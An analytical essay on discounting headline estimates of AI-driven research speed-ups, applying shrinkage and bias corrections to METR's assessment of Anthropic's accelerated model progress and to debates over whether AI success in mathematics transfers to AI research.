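Shrinkage corrects only for noise, so if everyone in a survey errs in the same direction, the forecaster should remove that bias before shrinking. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their estimate of 4x falls to 2.7x, which then shrinks to 1.8x.

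In a METR survey (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied their speed by a median of 3, but the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. (VibecodedThis reported a slightly higher range for value.) On a logarithmic scale, the change in value was between a third and two thirds of the change in speed. At that ratio, a 2.2-fold speed-up would multiply value by about 1.3 to 1.6.

The forecaster should not put those figures into the bottleneck formula. People who judge the value of all their work have presumably allowed for the parts that AI doesn't speed up, so the formula would count those parts twice. The table therefore lists the figures unconverted.

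This result transfers easily to AI research because Anthropic's employees already work on AI. A Phase I success rate or a count of crystals is almost no evidence about the speed of AI research, even if it passes the other steps. Such results are more useful for setting the prior, because they show how often impressive claims shrink when checked.

### Deducting for luck only once

A forecaster may have heard about the figure of 4 only because it was the most striking of many results. If the forecaster's prior is right, shrinking the number toward that prior already corrects for this winner's curse, so no further discount is needed for it.

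In the earlier example, twenty methods for speeding up a laboratory task were each tested once. If their true advantages instead vary as much as the errors in the test, the readings have a standard deviation of about 1.41 standard errors, so the best of the twenty is on average 1.87 × 1.41, or 2.64, standard errors above the mean. Because the two spreads are equal, w is 0.5, and shrinkage cuts 2.64 to 1.32, which is the average real lead once luck is removed. Someone who then subtracted another 1.87 for picking the best of twenty would get −0.55 and wrongly conclude that the winner was probably worse than average.

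In the original version of the example, no method had any advantage, so the true values have no spread, w is zero, and shrinkage removes the whole lead. In both versions, the prior already accounts for the rarity of large true effects. A reading of 4 is equally good evidence about one method whether or not someone else tested nineteen others.

Hidden failures need a separate correction when counting them would change a number in the formula. This can happen in at least three ways.

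If a company measures the same tool five times and reports only the best result, x itself is too high, by 1.16 standard errors on average. With σ at 0.5, a headline number of 4 should come down to about 2.2 before any shrinkage. The same applies when a company tries several endpoints or baselines on one set of data and publishes the most flattering result.

The headline speed-up is also too high when it averages only the teams that kept using the AI. If twelve teams kept using it and had a geometric mean speed-up of 4, while eight gave up and gained nothing (a speed-up of 1), the geometric mean for all twenty teams is 2.3.

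Finally, the prior may be too high if the forecaster based it on published successes. Shrinking one inflated number towards the average of other inflated numbers removes very little of the inflation. A prior should come from a set of cases chosen before anyone knew the results, such as all the tasks in a randomised trial.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

One headline number for forecasters to discount comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released in November 2026. After eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

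Commentators soon restated the finding with different baselines. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra compares the past year with the twelve months before it, and Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, compares the current pace with the pace a year ago. Stated more fully, the claim is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, measured by an index of mostly well-specified tasks.

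According to Bot Mutiny, the 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The acceleration Epoch AI reported does not cover all of "AI progress". Epoch found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

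METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, and said this was very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. An outside group did examine the data, so this case is better than the withdrawn MIT study, but forecasters still have to rely on METR's judgement.

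In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's estimate into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 and kept only the model runs that matched it. In the median run, AI becomes good enough by February 2027 for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers working without AI. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027.

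Filtering the runs in this way amounts to giving METR's estimate a weight of 1. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. A prior centred on 1.2 that gives 1.7 or more a 4% chance has a τ of about 0.2. METR said it would not be surprised by a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If that range covers 80% of the possibilities, σ is about 0.33. Shrinkage then reduces the 1.7 to 1.3. With a broader prior that gives 1.7 or more a 24% chance, shrinkage reduces it to 1.5.

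The forecaster should stop there and not apply the bottleneck formula. Anthropic's index tracks the output of the whole research process, so it already reflects any slowdown from bottlenecks.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, applied the square-root model in reverse. For AI to double the overall pace of progress, better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast, which would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the latter figure to perhaps 10, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

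The agreement between 10 and 12 is somewhat reassuring, but the 12 is also self-reported. Shrinking it the same way as the earlier 4 gives 3.8, slightly below Cotra's range. Either the staff judge their own speed better than most people do, or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or computing power limits research less than the square root implies.

### Discounting too much

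The shrunk estimate of 1.3 depends on a prior that had just failed badly. When a result occurs that was almost impossible under a model, the result, the model or both may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues took the surprise as a sign that their model was wrong and began looking for the mistake. A forecaster who keeps a narrow prior after such a surprise will discount every large number, including the true ones.

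The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November they calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the original scenario. Given this record, it seems wiser for forecasters to widen their prior than to shift it up or down.

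METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that a model completes about half the time. In January, Cotra forecast that the best model's time horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, the next model scored about 12 hours, which on a logarithmic scale is more than half the growth Cotra had expected for the whole year. But the confidence interval for that score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was compatible with both almost no progress and progress far beyond the forecast.

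The most predictable way to discount too much is to rely on old measurements. If the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes, an uplift of 1.2 measured a year ago would now be about 2.1. Using 2.1 as the prior centre in the worked example would raise the shrunk estimate from 2.2 to 2.9. METR's finding of a 19% slowdown in early 2025 is even less suitable as a prior for late 2026.

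Studies can also miss the people who gain most from AI, as METR's second trial probably did, and those people matter most for a forecast about AI laboratories. The laboratories also use models that outsiders can't test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and reported that the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure, so even the published scores may lag behind what those models can do.

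Personal experience has the same limits. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a commenter who uses AI every day at work says the claimed acceleration is "not what I am seeing at all". That may be true of the commenter's job, but it is weak evidence about researchers who use unreleased models to improve other models.

A company can also understate a number. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but a reader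 could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July.

The clearest warning to sceptics in 2026 came from mathematics. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He complains that people now dismiss each achievement once it has happened and name a harder one, which in effect shifts the baseline to protect a low estimate. Sceptics can guard against this by writing down in advance which result would change their mind, and by how much.

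### From mathematics to AI research

Forecasters disagree about whether the results in mathematics should also raise forecasts for AI research, which depends on how well the progress transfers. Patel thinks they should, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

Patel argues that mathematicians mainly want understanding, while AI companies mostly want changes that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Patel therefore expects a system that works through thousands of well-defined problems to be worth more to an AI company than to mathematics. Patel adds that many advances in AI combined existing ideas. For example, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

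The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This reply is strong when someone has already posed the right question, but AI researchers also have to choose which of many possible questions to use their computing power on.

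AI research also lacks anything like a proof checker, and a good experimental result can be luck. If an AI tries 1,000 useless changes to a training method and measures each with a typical error of 1%, the best will look about 3.2% better on average. The AI can rerun the most promising changes to check whether the gains are real, but this uses more computing power. Even a real gain on a small model may not carry over to a large one. OpenAI could let its model fail on most of 4,000 mathematics problems because each cost perhaps a few hundred dollars, but a company could not afford 4,000 failed experiments at the scale of its largest models.

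Still, a computer can score the results of much of AI research. AlphaEvolve, for example, produced a faster component for training Gemini, and there must be many more pieces of software like it to improve. Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI will do well on this part of AI research.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the rest to be harder. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. Epoch AI's test on its own research tasks supports the same conclusion. But an AI company doesn't need its systems to write good papers if they can find better training methods, and the mathematicians' experience shows how quickly a judgment about current models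 can become outdated.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, had seen the same results in mathematics and remained more cautious. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo puts the same chance above 50%. The two agreed that the gap was not very large. Erdil's 20% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4, so Erdil would move to 50% after a single observation that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming than if it is not.

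In the bottleneck formula, s is how many times faster AI does the work it can do, and p is the share of AI research that this work makes up. If s is very large, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when AI covers half the work and 20 when it covers 95%. The forecasters disagree mainly about p, but the results in mathematics are mainly evidence about s, so another famous theorem would do much less to settle their disagreement than evidence about p would.

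Anthropic has published one figure relevant to this share. Patel reports that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Even if Claude did all of that work instantly, the formula gives an overall speed-up of only 1.35, though Claude also helps with work that people lead. The growth is more striking than the 26% itself, but Anthropic decides what counts as leading. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with better models, which will give outsiders a way to check whether the share is really growing.
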